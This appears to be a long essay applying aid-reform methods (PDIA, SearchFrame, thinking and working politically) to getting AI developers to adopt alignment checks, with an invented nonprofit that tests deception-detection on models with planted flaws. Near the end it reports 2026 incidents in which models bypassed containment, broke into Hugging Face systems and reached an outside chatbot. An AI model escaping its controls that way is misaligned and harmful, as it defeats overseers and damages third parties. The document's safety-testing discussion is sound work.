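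The most serious difference is in the feedback. The Central African team could see within a couple of years whether ministries had spent their money. Many alignment methods are meant for systems more capable than any researchers can test now, so a team can iterate quickly and well, improve its results on every current model, and still not learn whether the method will work on the systems it is meant for.

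## Defining the problem and working in short cycles

How much a team learns from short cycles depends on what it sets out to learn. PDIA teams therefore agree on a problem and its causes before they try remedies, usually in rounds of two weeks or less.

A nonprofit with six researchers has published an interpretability method that examines the activity inside a language model as it answers a question and flags answers the model appears to treat internally as false. Other researchers have reproduced the results, but eighteen months later, no AI developer uses the method when deciding whether to release a model. The nonprofit has money for one more year.

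### Stating the problem

If someone asked the nonprofit's director to name the problem, the director would probably say that developers haven't adopted the method. *Building capability by delivering results* (Andrews, Pritchett and colleagues, 2015) observes that aid workers also tend to name the lack of a solution, such as a country's lack of a procurement system. This kind of answer chooses a remedy before anyone has examined the problem. It also gives other people little reason to care, since a missing procurement system mostly bothers those who already want one. In an article from Harvard Kennedy School, Salimah Samji, who directs the programme that teaches PDIA, says the rush to solutions is so strong that it takes real effort to stop people.

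To get past this, a team works through six questions:

- What is the problem, and how would we measure it?
- Why does it matter? (The team repeats this one until the answer involves people other than itself.)
- To whom does it matter?
- Who needs to care more?
- How can we get them to pay more attention?
- What will it look like when it is solved, and what would progress look like in six months or a year?

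In one teaching example, a reformer in Malawi starts from the weakness of the country's Anti-Corruption Bureau. That weakness matters because corruption continues, and corruption matters because it takes money meant for medicines and textbooks. Few members of parliament worry about the bureau, but many would worry about clinics in their own constituencies running out of medicine. The reformer therefore counts the problem as solved when clinics are stocked and there are enough textbooks, both of which can be measured in each constituency. Strengthening the bureau is only one of several ways to achieve this.

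Sweden went through something similar in the early 1990s, although nobody there was using PDIA. Finance ministry staff had been importing budgeting reforms since the 1960s with little effect. Then a financial crisis hit, and by 1992 the deficit was about 11 percent of GDP. Most observers blamed the crisis and high spending. A group of budget experts worked with a German economist to show that Sweden had the second-lowest score on an index of budget systems, level with Italy and Greece, and that countries with higher scores controlled their spending better. They presented these findings, and what a reformed system could achieve, mainly to members of parliament, whose support they needed most. Far-reaching reforms followed. The crisis might have forced some of them anyway, but parliament could have cut spending without changing the budget system.

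The people who answer the questions should include both agitators and decision-makers, all from inside the organisation that has to change. None of the nonprofit's staff works for a developer, so they could only guess at the answers. As an invented example, suppose the nonprofit persuades two people who write one developer's pre-release safety assessments, and the manager who approves releases, to go through the questions with it.

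| Question | The nonprofit's answer alone | The answer with the developer's staff |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | No developer uses our method | Our tests could miss a model that hides bad behaviour, and we don't know how often |
| Why does it matter? | The method works | A manager may approve a dangerous model because of a clean report |
| To whom does it matter? | Interpretability researchers | The assessment staff, the manager and the company's customers |
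| Who needs to care more? | Developers | The manager, who assumes that the current tests are enough |
| How can we get their attention? | Publish another paper | Plant flaws in some models on purpose and count how many the tests miss |
| What would "solved" look like? | Every developer uses our method | The release process catches at least eight of ten planted flaws, and nobody releases a flagged model until someone has explained the flag |

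The nonprofit's method doesn't appear in the second set of answers, and the company might solve the problem without it. That is uncomfortable for an organisation whose reputation rests on the method. Andrews and his co-authors warn of development professionals who end up selling the solutions they already have, and a research group can easily do the same. A funder could ask the director what finding would lead the team to set its own method aside. If no finding would, the team has probably not defined a problem yet.

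### Finding causes and places to start

A large problem, such as corruption or a release process that misses deception, often has no obvious first step. The team breaks it down by asking why it exists, then asking why about each answer, often about five times. Toyota developed this technique to trace faults in car production. The team puts the answers into a fishbone diagram, with the problem at the head, the main causes as bones along the spine, and smaller causes branching off them.

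One bone in the Malawi example starts with inflated prices for government purchases. Prices are inflated because officials are in a rush and leave procurement procedures half finished. They are in a rush because decisions to buy come late every year, after late decisions on the budget. A late budget is much easier to work on than corruption. The facilitator asks for evidence of each cause. If a cause lacks evidence, the team marks it with an asterisk and looks for evidence later.

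Asking people who didn't help draw the diagram can change it completely. In a country that Andrews and colleagues disguise as "Mantia", industry officials wanted to create jobs in a weak sector of the economy and planned to do so by cutting the regulations that counted against the country in the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings. But when they asked firms why employment was low, few of the 42 complaints they collected concerned those regulations. Some firms wanted financial help to innovate, although the government already had an innovation fund that nobody was using.

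The nonprofit's questions might produce this chain of answers. The assessment staff don't use the method because it takes three weeks and they have four days. It takes three weeks because it examines every layer of the model. It does so because the researchers designed it for a paper, where completeness mattered more than speed. They designed it that way because nobody had asked the assessment staff how long they had. The researchers could have spent another year improving the method's accuracy without learning this.

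A fishbone diagram records what a particular group believes, and it can make guesses look like findings. It also shows causes as separate when they may reinforce one another. PDIA facilitators deliberately accept some of this risk. In *Learning to Target for Economic Diversification*, an account of a project in Sri Lanka, Andrews, Ariyasinghe and colleagues (2017) acknowledge a trade-off between thorough diagnosis and an early start. They favour the early start because, in their experience, consultants and aid agencies spend too long on diagnosis.

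The team then decides where to start by judging three conditions for each cause:

- **Authority** is the legal, political, organisational or personal support that the team needs in order to act.
- **Acceptance** is the willingness of the people affected to agree that change is needed and to live with the consequences.
- **Ability** is the time, money, skill and other resources that the work requires.

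The team rates each condition as low, medium or high and writes down the assumptions behind the rating. Where all three are high, it can push for a large change at once. Where one is low, the team keeps the cause on the diagram but first works to supply what is missing. Sweden's reformers started with measures that already had support, such as a new budget calendar that officials had tried before. Fiscal rules and a shift of budget powers from parliament to the finance ministry came five to ten years later, once politicians accepted them.

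The ratings for the invented case might look like this.

| Cause | Authority | Acceptance | Ability | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured how many hidden flaws the current tests miss | High | High | High | Measure it |
| The nonprofit's method takes three weeks, and the release timetable allows four days | High | Medium: engineers doubt that a faster version would be accurate | Medium | Try faster alternatives |
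| The release checklist has no place for evidence from inside a model | Low: only a vice-president can change it | Low | High | Build support before proposing a change |
| Nobody has to account for a flaw that the tests missed | Low | Low | Low | Find out who investigates failures now |

The last two causes may matter most, since even a fast and accurate tool has no effect if decision-makers ignore it. A research group will be tempted to stay with the first two causes, where the work is technical and pleasant. The table at least shows a funder which causes the group has neglected.

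### Looking for ideas

Reformers usually compare current practice with a "best practice" from elsewhere. Andrews and colleagues add two more sources of ideas and arrange all four in a "design space" with two axes. One axis shows whether people in the setting know how to carry out an idea and have permission to do it. The other shows whether anyone has seen the idea solve the problem.

*Existing practice* is feasible but has fallen short. It is still worth examining, because the people who do the work often have ideas for improving it that nobody has rewarded them for suggesting. *Latent practice* is what people could already do with their present resources if someone pressed them to. In Burundi, school textbooks had sat in a warehouse for years. Officials who were told to deliver them with no new money eventually asked members of parliament to take them to the schools, which the members had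 always been available to do but had never been asked to.

*Positive deviance* means that someone in the same setting has already solved the problem while most others have not. In a town where many infants die, some households will lose none, and it is worth finding out what they do differently. *External best practice* has worked elsewhere but may not suit local skills or politics. Andrews and colleagues recommend looking at several foreign models, because people tend to find one and stop.

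A team should have at least two ideas for each cause it works on and try more than one at a time. According to Andrews and colleagues, the team usually learns something from each idea, and the eventual solution combines parts of several. Rwanda's system for managing the performance of its municipalities, for example, combined block grants based on a foreign model, new planning methods, and a revived local tradition of performance contracts.

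The rule is hard for a small team to follow. Six researchers who split into two groups may do both jobs badly, and two large experiments on a big model can cost more than the whole grant. The rule works best when trials are small enough that a second one takes little extra work or money. Its main benefit is that a team with two ideas is less likely to defend either of them.

The invented nonprofit searches the design space for a check that fits into four days. Its own method counts as external practice, and needs adapting. Inside the company, it discovers that the engineers who investigate failures after release have a simple tool for reading a model's internal activity, which nobody uses before release. This is positive deviance. The team settles on two first steps:

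1. Two of the nonprofit's researchers cut their method down to the few layers that matter most, and time it.
2. An engineer from the company's investigations group runs the existing tool on models that are still awaiting release.

Both groups will use the same six copies of a small model. Another engineer will plant a flaw in three of them without telling the testers which, and the assessment staff will run their usual tests on all six for comparison. Six copies are far too few to measure accuracy but enough to show whether either idea is practical.

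### Cycles of work

A PDIA cycle has four stages. The team first specifies its steps, including who will do what and when they will start and finish. It then takes those steps. At the end of the agreed period, it stops to work out together what it achieved, what it learned, and what to do next. Finally, it reports to its authorisers, the people whose permission it depends on, and they consider whether the problem is solved. If it is, the team stops and helps the solution spread. If not, the team revises its ideas and begins another cycle.

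The first cycles can be very short. Andrews and colleagues describe a team from the courts, prosecution service and justice ministry of "Nostria". The country is almost certainly Mozambique, since the details closely match a Mozambican case they recount elsewhere. Donors had spent five years on an electronic system for managing court cases, without results. The new team wanted to know where the country most needed judges and other resources, so that it could strengthen its requests for funding.

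Each member's first task was to list the data their organisation held by the next afternoon. The organisations held more than anyone had expected. The next task was to bring the data to a meeting the following day. Only half of the members brought anything, mostly stacks of unusable paper, because their superiors, who had supposedly endorsed the project, would not let them share the data. The members asked for explicit permission, and two days later they all arrived with laptops. Their superiors had agreed that the others could look at the files but not copy them. Half of the members couldn't find their files or use Excel, although some held statistical or budget posts, so those who could taught the rest. After seven months the team had a spreadsheet that showed where judges were lacking.

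The team discovered within days that its support was weaker than it had assumed and that its members lacked basic skills. A five-year project to build software had ended without addressing either problem. The spreadsheet was less impressive than the system the donors had wanted, but the team could use it to prepare a budget request.

A team can draw the wrong lesson from a cycle, for example by blaming a failure on whoever missed the meeting or generalising from one bad week. Facilitators therefore ask whether anyone disagrees with a lesson or has had a different experience. Researchers can do better by writing down what they expect before each trial.

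Suppose the invented team finishes its first two weeks. The cut-down method took three days and flagged two of the three flawed copies and one clean copy. The investigations tool never ran, because it needs internal records that people outside that group are not allowed to see. The assessment staff's usual tests caught one flaw. At the reflection meeting, the team concludes that speed is no longer the main obstacle, but that permission to see the records might be. The manager hears this the next day and offers to ask the security department.

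### The SearchFrame

Many donors will not fund work without a written plan, so Andrews and colleagues designed the SearchFrame as a substitute for the logframe. It sets a fixed goal, which is the team's description of the situation once the problem is solved. For each of several intermediate "focal points", the team states what it expects to have learned or achieved by then. The early expectations are precise, and the later ones describe only what the team hopes will follow. The SearchFrame shows how many cycles should fit between one focal point and the next, but only the first cycle has detailed steps and dates. The team also records assumptions, lessons and adjustments for each focal point, and the funder receives this record after every cycle, with any proposed changes to the plan.

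This is how the invented team's SearchFrame might look before and after its first cycle.

| Part | At the start | After the first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Within four days, the release process catches at least eight of ten planted flaws, with at most one false alarm in ten clean copies. Nobody releases a flagged model until someone has explained the flag | Unchanged |
| Focal point 1: month 2, after four cycles | We know how many planted flaws the current tests miss and whether either new check fits into four days | Unchanged, but now due in month 3 |
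| Focal point 2: month 6, provisional | One check, or a combination, has run alongside a real release without affecting it | Unchanged |
| Focal point 3: month 11, provisional | The manager has used the result in a release decision | Unchanged |
| Next cycle in detail | Days 1–4: an engineer plants flaws in three of six copies. Days 5–9: both groups and the assessment staff test all six. Day 10: reflection. Day 11: report to the manager | Days 1–2: the manager asks security for access to the records. Days 3–9: the researchers test a revised method on six new copies. Days 10–11: as before |
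| Assumptions | Planted flaws resemble flaws that arise on their own; the investigations group can share its tool | The second was wrong; the first remains untested |
| Lessons | None yet | The short method fits the timetable; access to records is an obstacle |
| Adjustments | None yet | One extra month for the first focal point; the manager joins the work on access |

With a logframe, the nonprofit would probably have committed to delivering a faster tool, a user guide and two workshops for developers. The SearchFrame instead commits it to finding out how often the current tests fail, and the funder can check on a set date whether it has done so.

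Holding the team to account gets harder later on, because every focal point except the goal can move, and a team that explains its changes well could keep moving them for years. The SearchFrame prompts regular reviews but doesn't specify which result should end the work, so a funder also needs to agree in advance on conditions for dropping a strategy. The goal itself assumes that planted flaws are at least as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier, the company could meet its target and still release a deceptive model, so the assumption has to stay in the record until someone tests it.

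### Choosing industries in Sri Lanka

The most detailed published example of the whole procedure comes from Sri Lanka, whose exports had hardly changed in over two decades. The government wanted foreign investors to start new industries but didn't know which ones to pursue. Donors had given one list of target industries to the Board of Investment and a different one to the Export Development Board. The experts who drew up such lists had usually not taught officials how to produce or update them.

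In August 2016, officials asked Harvard's Center for International Development for the best method of choosing industries. The Harvard staff replied that no standard method really existed, and the government agreed to set up a team to develop its own. The team's members came from several departments of the Board of Investment, with two from the Export Development Board, and they kept their ordinary jobs. It was one of five teams that worked on related problems with Harvard facilitators from September 2016 to March 2017.

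At the opening workshop, the team defined its problem as a failure to identify products and services that could attract foreign investment and raise exports. This statement is doubtful by PDIA's own standard, because it comes close to defining the problem as a missing solution, in this case a list of products and services. The members did connect the problem to jobs, the balance of payments, regional development and new technology. They drew a fishbone diagram and scored each cause from 1 to 10 for how critical it was and for how easily they could act on it, a simplified version of the test of authority, acceptance and ability. Inconsistent policies and obsolete laws scored high on importance, but the team could not act on them. It chose to work on the lack of a targeting method and the shortage of suitable land, and soon added poor coordination between agencies.

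The team then set goals for two months, one month and two weeks ahead, and worked in two-week "push periods". At the end of each period, the members answered the three reflection questions, and sometimes a fourth about their concerns. The check-ins alternated between a discussion with a facilitator, at first by Skype, and a larger monthly session where all the teams presented their work and voted on which had made the most progress. The table follows Andrews and colleagues' account of the first seven check-ins.

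| Check-in, 2016 | What the team had learned | What it did as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | The World Bank and Harvard both had methods to share; other agencies were slow to help with data | Decided to try out methods on a set of practice industries |
| Early October | A World Bank list of five questions was useful, but too general to rank industries | Split the questions into narrower ones, such as what kinds of jobs an industry would bring |
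| Third week of October | The team now had 35 variables, but lacked some of the data and the skill to analyse it | Divided up the data collection and held training sessions in late afternoons and on Saturdays |
| 9 November | The government had no central record of available land, and more than 60 agencies affected investment | Listed the ten most important agencies and planned to meet them; dropped one of the World Bank's questions as redundant |
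| 22 November | Other agencies held much of the data that the team would need in future | Started looking for ways to secure lasting access |
| 7 December | A donor had presented its own list to ministers, who had not seen the team's work | Set out to have a list for political leaders by the end of the month |
| 22 December | The minister had asked for results within days, and the team had produced them | Sought the minister's approval to ask agencies about land |

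The team rated each industry on its current strength in Sri Lanka, its appeal to investors and its likely effect on the economy. It converted its data to a common scale on which zero is average, and combined the three ratings:

score = w₁ × current strength + w₂ × market and investor interest + w₃ × likely impact

The weights add up to 1, and they made a great difference to the ranking, as three of the industries show.

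| Industry | Current strength | Market and investor interest | Likely impact | Score with weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | Score with weights 0, 0.33, 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.78 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Industrial machinery | −0.59 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Solar panels | −0.85 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

When the formula gave some weight to current strength, clothing ranked first, but Sri Lanka already had a large clothing industry. The team told the minister that a country trying to diversify should put more weight on the other two ratings. Because the team had built the formula, it could explain this choice and show how different weights would change the ranking. The ministers who received the donor's list could not examine the choices behind it in this way.

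By December the team had a database of more than 70 data points on each of more than 70 industries. Several members said they had never worked on such a thorough exercise. But a Harvard researcher had joined the team, trained its members and collected some of the data, and colleagues at Harvard merged the datasets in time for the minister's request. The account does not show whether the officials could have repeated the exercise alone.

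The Harvard facilitators wrote most of the account, with the team members and the officials who had authorised the work as co-authors. They drew on reports written every two weeks rather than memory, and the team members could object to the story. But everyone who reviewed the account had a reason to think the work had gone well, and it was written at the seventh of fourteen planned check-ins. As evidence that PDIA made the difference, the account compares the work with the years of talk that came before and with the donor's list, which it describes in one place as covering fewer than seven industries and in another as covering nine or ten. Neither comparison shows what the same officials would have done with the same help but no two-week cycles.

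Later reports describe more tangible results. For *Re-visiting the "Sector Targeting" study*, written about a year and a half afterwards, Tillekeratne interviewed three of the Board of Investment officials behind the study. They said it had shaped the Board's corporate plan for 2017–2020 and the national export strategy. A team working on land assessed more than 80 plots, and the government chose three sites for new industrial zones, its first in over 15 years. Officials also found that a solar investment needed approval from 36 agencies, and the government set up a committee to coordinate them. Tillekeratne was Harvard's project officer in Sri Lanka, so this account is not independent either.

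The best-known result is a planned solar panel factory. The Growth Lab, a research group in the same Harvard centre, published an account by a member of the sister team that sought investors. According to it, a leading Chinese manufacturer visited Sri Lanka, chose a site and asked for policy changes, which a cabinet committee approved. The company was starting on the project when the account was written. Neither this account nor Tillekeratne's reports a finished factory or any change in what Sri Lanka exports.

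It is also unclear how much the targeting work contributed to the factory. Tillekeratne presents solar panels as a winner of the ranking, but *Learning to Engage New Investors for Economic Diversification* (Andrews, Ariyasinghe and colleagues 2017) reports that the investor team had already picked them as a practice industry at its opening workshop in September 2016, before the targeting team had a method. In the December ranking, solar panels came behind medical devices. The ranking may have confirmed a choice that officials had already made. It still gave the investor team evidence to show ministers and companies, but the earlier choice weakens the claim that the study led to the factory.

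Short cycles did not keep everyone motivated, either. In a Growth Lab account, a coach who worked with the investor team recalled that the team lost momentum in its sixth and seventh months, when it had sent out sales materials and received no promising replies. Almost every month, a team or one of its members went through a slump, and the coach regarded motivating them as perhaps the most important part of the job. *Making Problem Driven Governance Possible* (2026) treats the capability for problem-driven work as underpinning methods like PDIA. A funder who supplies worksheets and meeting dates but no coach may be leaving out what made them effective.

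### Research that needs longer cycles

Two-week cycles suited the Sri Lankan team because that was usually long enough to get an answer from another agency or try a new dataset. Some alignment research gives no useful answer in that time. A large training experiment may run for months, and stopping it early can waste most of what it cost. The people running a programme that trains new researchers will not know for years whether those researchers do good work. Theory can take even longer, particularly when the hard part is deciding what to prove.

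PDIA facilitators judge early progress by what a team has learned and whom it has newly involved, assuming that solutions will follow. This is reasonable over a few months, but a theorist can learn something every fortnight for five years without getting closer to an answer. Theoretical work therefore needs intermediate goals that are clear enough for an outsider to tell when the researcher has missed one.

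Those points can describe knowledge instead of products. The first focal point in the Malawi example is that the team has identified every loophole through which money leaves the budget. It closes the loopholes later. A theorist trying to define what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction reliably could use the same approach. These points are invented:

| Time | Intermediate point | What would count as missing it |
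|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | A written list of cases that any definition must handle, including those that defeated earlier proposals | Experts in the field quickly name important cases that are not on it |
| Month 8 | Two rival definitions tested against every case, or an argument that no definition of this kind can work | Vague definitions that could give either answer in several cases |
| Month 14 | One definition that has survived outside criticism, with at least one consequence for how developers should train or test a system | The definition survives only because nobody can say what would contradict it |

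A negative result can satisfy the second point, which matters because a theorist who can succeed only by finding a definition has a reason to keep defending a bad one. Working on two definitions also follows PDIA's rule of trying at least two ideas, with little extra work. The theorist may need months to invent a definition, but a critic can often find a counterexample within days. Short cycles should therefore be used for criticism, once a definition has been proposed.

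A team planning a long experiment can do most of its adapting before the experiment starts. It can run two-week cycles on small models to find faults in the design, then write down what it expects from the full run and what it would do after each likely result. Once the full run begins, the reviews only need to check for technical faults.

Methods meant for systems that don't exist yet need another kind of intermediate point. The invented nonprofit cannot test its method on the models of three years from now, but it can write down how many planted flaws it expects the method to catch in the developer's next model, and run the test when that model arrives. If the method falls well short of the prediction on two successive models, the team has learned something about the method's prospects that progress on the current model would not have shown.

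## Working with the people who must adopt the results

The invented nonprofit's next obstacle is getting permission, because one of the two checks it is trying needs internal records that few people may see. Thinking and working politically (TWP) deals with this part of the work, which a fishbone diagram doesn't help with. It involves working out who can grant permission, what they want, and who might persuade them.

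### The principles and the ten questions

TWP's three principles are to analyse power, work through influential local people and stay flexible about how to reach the goal. Roll advises programmes to cover conflicting interests in their analysis, and to work through several people who hold power or can broker between those who do, rather than rely on one partner organisation. Programmes also have to analyse their own donor and find out what it will and won't negotiate.

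Aid agencies have accepted most of this in principle but seldom acted on it. Roll cites a 2020 evaluation of governance advice by GIZ, Germany's state-owned aid organisation, which found that projects examined political will and the power to enforce decisions only in isolated cases. The American inspector general for Afghanistan concluded in 2021 that projects meant to reduce conflict had often made it worse for lack of local knowledge, and had even accidentally funded insurgents.

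A formal political analysis takes months. A consultant writes a long report before the programme begins, and by the second year half the people it describes have changed jobs. In 2016 David Hudson, Heather Marquette and Sam Waldock published a much shorter version called "everyday political analysis". It has ten questions about one person, five on what the person wants and five on the room for change. Colleagues can answer them in one conversation and repeat them when circumstances change. The table paraphrases the questions and applies them to the invented developer's head of security, who controls the records.

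| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| What does this person want? | No leaks, and no blame for one |
| Does that fit the person's beliefs? | Yes: every extra user is a risk |
| What constraints does the person face? | A rule against outsiders seeing internal records; little staff time for exceptions |
| Who or what influences the person? | The chief operating officer, and a leak last spring |
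| What do colleagues think is proper? | In security, nobody gets into trouble for refusing |
| Is this the key decision-maker? | For outsiders, yes. For employees, the investigations group can decide |
| Who are possible allies? | Investigations engineers who want more people to use their tool |
| When does the decision come up? | At a monthly access review, which stops for two weeks before a release |
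| Will the present way of putting the request work? | "Research access" won't. "Catching a model that steals data" might |
| What else is this person trying to win? | A larger budget for monitoring |

These answers change what the nonprofit should request. It had been about to ask for access for its own researchers, which is the request most likely to fail. Before the access review stops for the next release, it can instead ask for an employee of the investigations group to run the tool and pass on only the scores.

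All ten answers are guesses about someone's motives, made by people who want something from that person. A team can test these guesses by writing down what it expects the head of security to say and then checking whether it was right. It should not write anything it would be ashamed to let the head of security read.

### Coalitions and permission

A coalition, in this sense, is a group of people who want the same step for different reasons. The investigations engineers want recognition for their tool, the head of security wants to catch data theft, and the release manager wants to avoid approving a model that later embarrasses the company. None of them has to care about alignment. But each ally pulls the work toward their own goal, and a check designed to please the head of security may become very good at catching theft but miss other kinds of deception.

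The people whose permission matters, known as the authorising environment, seldom work in one office. Some can approve a step, others can only block it, and a larger number just need to leave it alone. Support can also disappear suddenly when a sponsor resigns, a department is reorganised or a launch date moves forward. It is therefore safer to ask for a small permission for a fixed period than for general approval, to have supporters in more than one reporting line, and to check at the end of every cycle that each still supports the work. A short written record of who agreed to what, and why, helps a successor understand the commitments they are taking over.

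### Coalitions for Change in the Philippines

The best-known TWP programme is Coalitions for Change, which the Asia Foundation, an American nonprofit, has run in the Philippines since 2012 in partnership with the Australian embassy. The foundation had already helped win the land-titling law that Booth studied. Coalitions for Change gives small teams of local reformers a goal and modest funding, lets them decide how to reach it, and expects some of them to fail. Sidel and Faustino's *Thinking and Working Politically in Development* describes the programme's work on taxes, schools, land, elections, infrastructure, disasters and armed conflict.

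The Philippine tax reform is the clearest case. Since 1997 the country had taxed cigarettes in four price bands, and older brands stayed in the band that matched their 1996 price, even if their price later changed. Finance officials knew that the technical solution was a single, much higher rate. But the dominant manufacturer and legislators from tobacco-growing provinces had repeatedly stopped or weakened attempts at reform.

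President Benigno Aquino III had also promised voters no new taxes, so a campaign to raise revenue had poor prospects. The reformers largely dropped the revenue argument and presented the bill as a health measure, with most of the new money reserved for health care. This brought in doctors and the health department, who had had little reason to care about price bands. Action for Economic Reforms, a Manila advocacy group that the programme supported, supplied analysis and helped keep the groups together. British American Tobacco also lobbied for the change, because the old bands protected its main competitor.

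The reformers also gave up some of the substance. The original bill was meant to raise about 60 billion pesos in its first year. The House passed a version worth roughly half that, with the single rate phased in over several years. In October 2012 the chair of the Senate's tax committee proposed a bill that would have raised at most a third of the original sum. After a public outcry the chair gave up the post, a successor restored much of what had been cut, and in December the Senate approved the final text by ten votes to nine. The tax on the cheapest cigarettes rose from under 3 pesos a pack to 12, and by 2017 the tax on every pack was 30 pesos. The law raised about 50 billion pesos in extra revenue in its first year. Surveys found that about 30 percent of adults used tobacco in 2009 and 24 percent in 2015.

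A plan fixed at the start of 2012 would probably have set a revenue target and left out doctors. The Asia Foundation's *On the Right Tack* (2023) opens by citing the political scientist Rachel Kleinfeld, who wrote that development moves like a sailboat while donors have to plan as if it moved like a train.

The programme's work on schools began by asking why money for new classrooms was going unspent while schools were overcrowded, according to The Asia Foundation's *Thinking and Working Politically, a Conversation with Jaime Faustino*. In the densest cities, much of the difficulty was that schools had no land left to build on. A donor who looked only at the overcrowding would have missed this and offered to pay for more classrooms. LSE's *Promoting policy reforms in the Philippines* lists measures against overcrowding among the reforms that followed, along with polling places that disabled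 voters can reach and more open decisions about local roads.

That page also quotes a senior adviser at the Asia Foundation, which ran the programme, as saying that each reform took less time and money than conventional projects would have. LSE calls Sidel's analysis independent, but Sidel wrote the book with Faustino, who works for the foundation, and the foundation released it with the embassy. The Asia Foundation's *New Book on Thinking and Working Politically in the Philippines* does promise lessons from successes and also from failures, which most writing on TWP leaves out. The tax passed by one vote, so the campaign was quite plausibly decisive, but so were the president's support, the finance department and the tobacco company.

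### Who decides at an AI developer

OpenAI is a useful example because it published a lot about its procedures in 2026. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Company leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, so a research group that convinces the advisory group could still have its proposal rejected. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

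In the table, the gains and losses are inferences from people's positions, since nobody has stated them publicly in this form.

| Decision | Who has a say | What a better check offers them | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to start or continue a large training run | Research leaders, security staff, the advisory group, company leaders | Early warning if a model escapes its limits; grounds for carrying on | Delay, while rivals keep training |
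| Whether to give a model to staff or the public | Assessment staff, the advisory group, company leaders, with the board committee watching | Less risk of a public failure; a record to show regulators | A later launch, or a written warning on file if they launch anyway |
| How much to spend on safety | Company leaders, under pressure from investors, customers, staff and governments | Fewer emergency stops; easier hiring of researchers who care about safety | People and computing capacity that products could have used |

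A manager who approves a model after an ambiguous written warning will have to explain the decision if something goes wrong, but would not be at fault after a clean report. This alone is enough to turn managers against a tool that produces many ambiguous warnings, so the nonprofit may gain more supporters by reducing false alarms than by catching one more planted flaw.

Events change these calculations. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites that incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding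 back its largest planned run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, chief executive Sam Altman was discussing a pause coordinated with rivals. On September 20 a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

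That second pause lasted eleven days, which is too short to begin a study. METR and Redwood Research published investigations of the July incident, but few other groups could have assigned people to it in time. An outside group that wants to be useful in the next such period needs to have the contract and security checks settled beforehand and a version of its tool already running on the developer's systems. The opportunity ends when training resumes, when a launch date is near or when a competitor releases something better.

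### Changing the plan after the changes of 2026

OpenAI explained its new safety arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes them in detail. A model moves from research to staff use to public release, and needs a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it thinks alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk.

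The nonprofit had aimed at the last review, before public release, where it has four days. If its developer adopted the same stages, the review before staff use might be a better target. At that point the model is about to gain access to the company's systems, so the head of security has a direct interest in the result. There may also be less pressure from a launch date. But the researchers would have to work on the company's premises, with models they may not be free to discuss.

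OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. A benchmark score is hard to use in such an argument, so the nonprofit could write up its result as a claim that a reviewer can challenge. It could claim that its check finds at least eight in ten models with a planted flaw, and state that the claim fails if natural flaws leave different traces inside the model. OpenAI is still developing the framework, and a group could easily spend six months perfecting a format that the company then abandons. So the nonprofit should first try this on a single page and ask a reviewer whether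 the page would have changed any decision.

The October revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, calls for a different adjustment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in practice, so a group studying the model's general conduct has little reason to start again. But the revision adds a section on supporting human oversight, under which a model should accept correction and shutdown and report signs that oversight has been compromised. Under another passage, the model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. Researchers can turn both into experiments, for example by disabling a monitor partway through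 a task and counting how often the model mentions it.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach nothing about difficult cases. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance the new text strikes. A group with a collection of hard cases could send it in now with very little effort, but should assume that nobody will read it until someone at OpenAI asks for it.

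New laws add adopters outside the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit that law and the European Union's rules. The framework extends the company's assessments in some cases to models that only staff use, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. Researchers who study that danger can now offer to help with an assessment the company has publicly said it makes.

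New York's law starts on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. That leaves little time to work out what a model did, so a group with tools for examining a model's internal activity might put some effort into reconstructing incidents. In Illinois, annual independent audits of large developers begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Auditors will need tests that someone unfamiliar with them can run with limited access. The nonprofit has money for one year and may not exist when the audits begin, so it should find out now whether any likely auditor would use its planted-flaw test, and write the instructions for that auditor.

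### Less to offer than a donor

A ministry tolerates a donor's visits partly because the donor pays for things, but an AI developer that spends billions on computing doesn't need a research group's grant. The developer may even be the one paying, since developers hire alignment researchers and sometimes pay outside groups for their work.

Outsiders can bring time for problems that staff never get to, a judgement the public may trust more than the company's own, and evidence for employees already arguing for a change. They can also put some pressure on the company by threatening to publish, but a group that does this often will lose its access.

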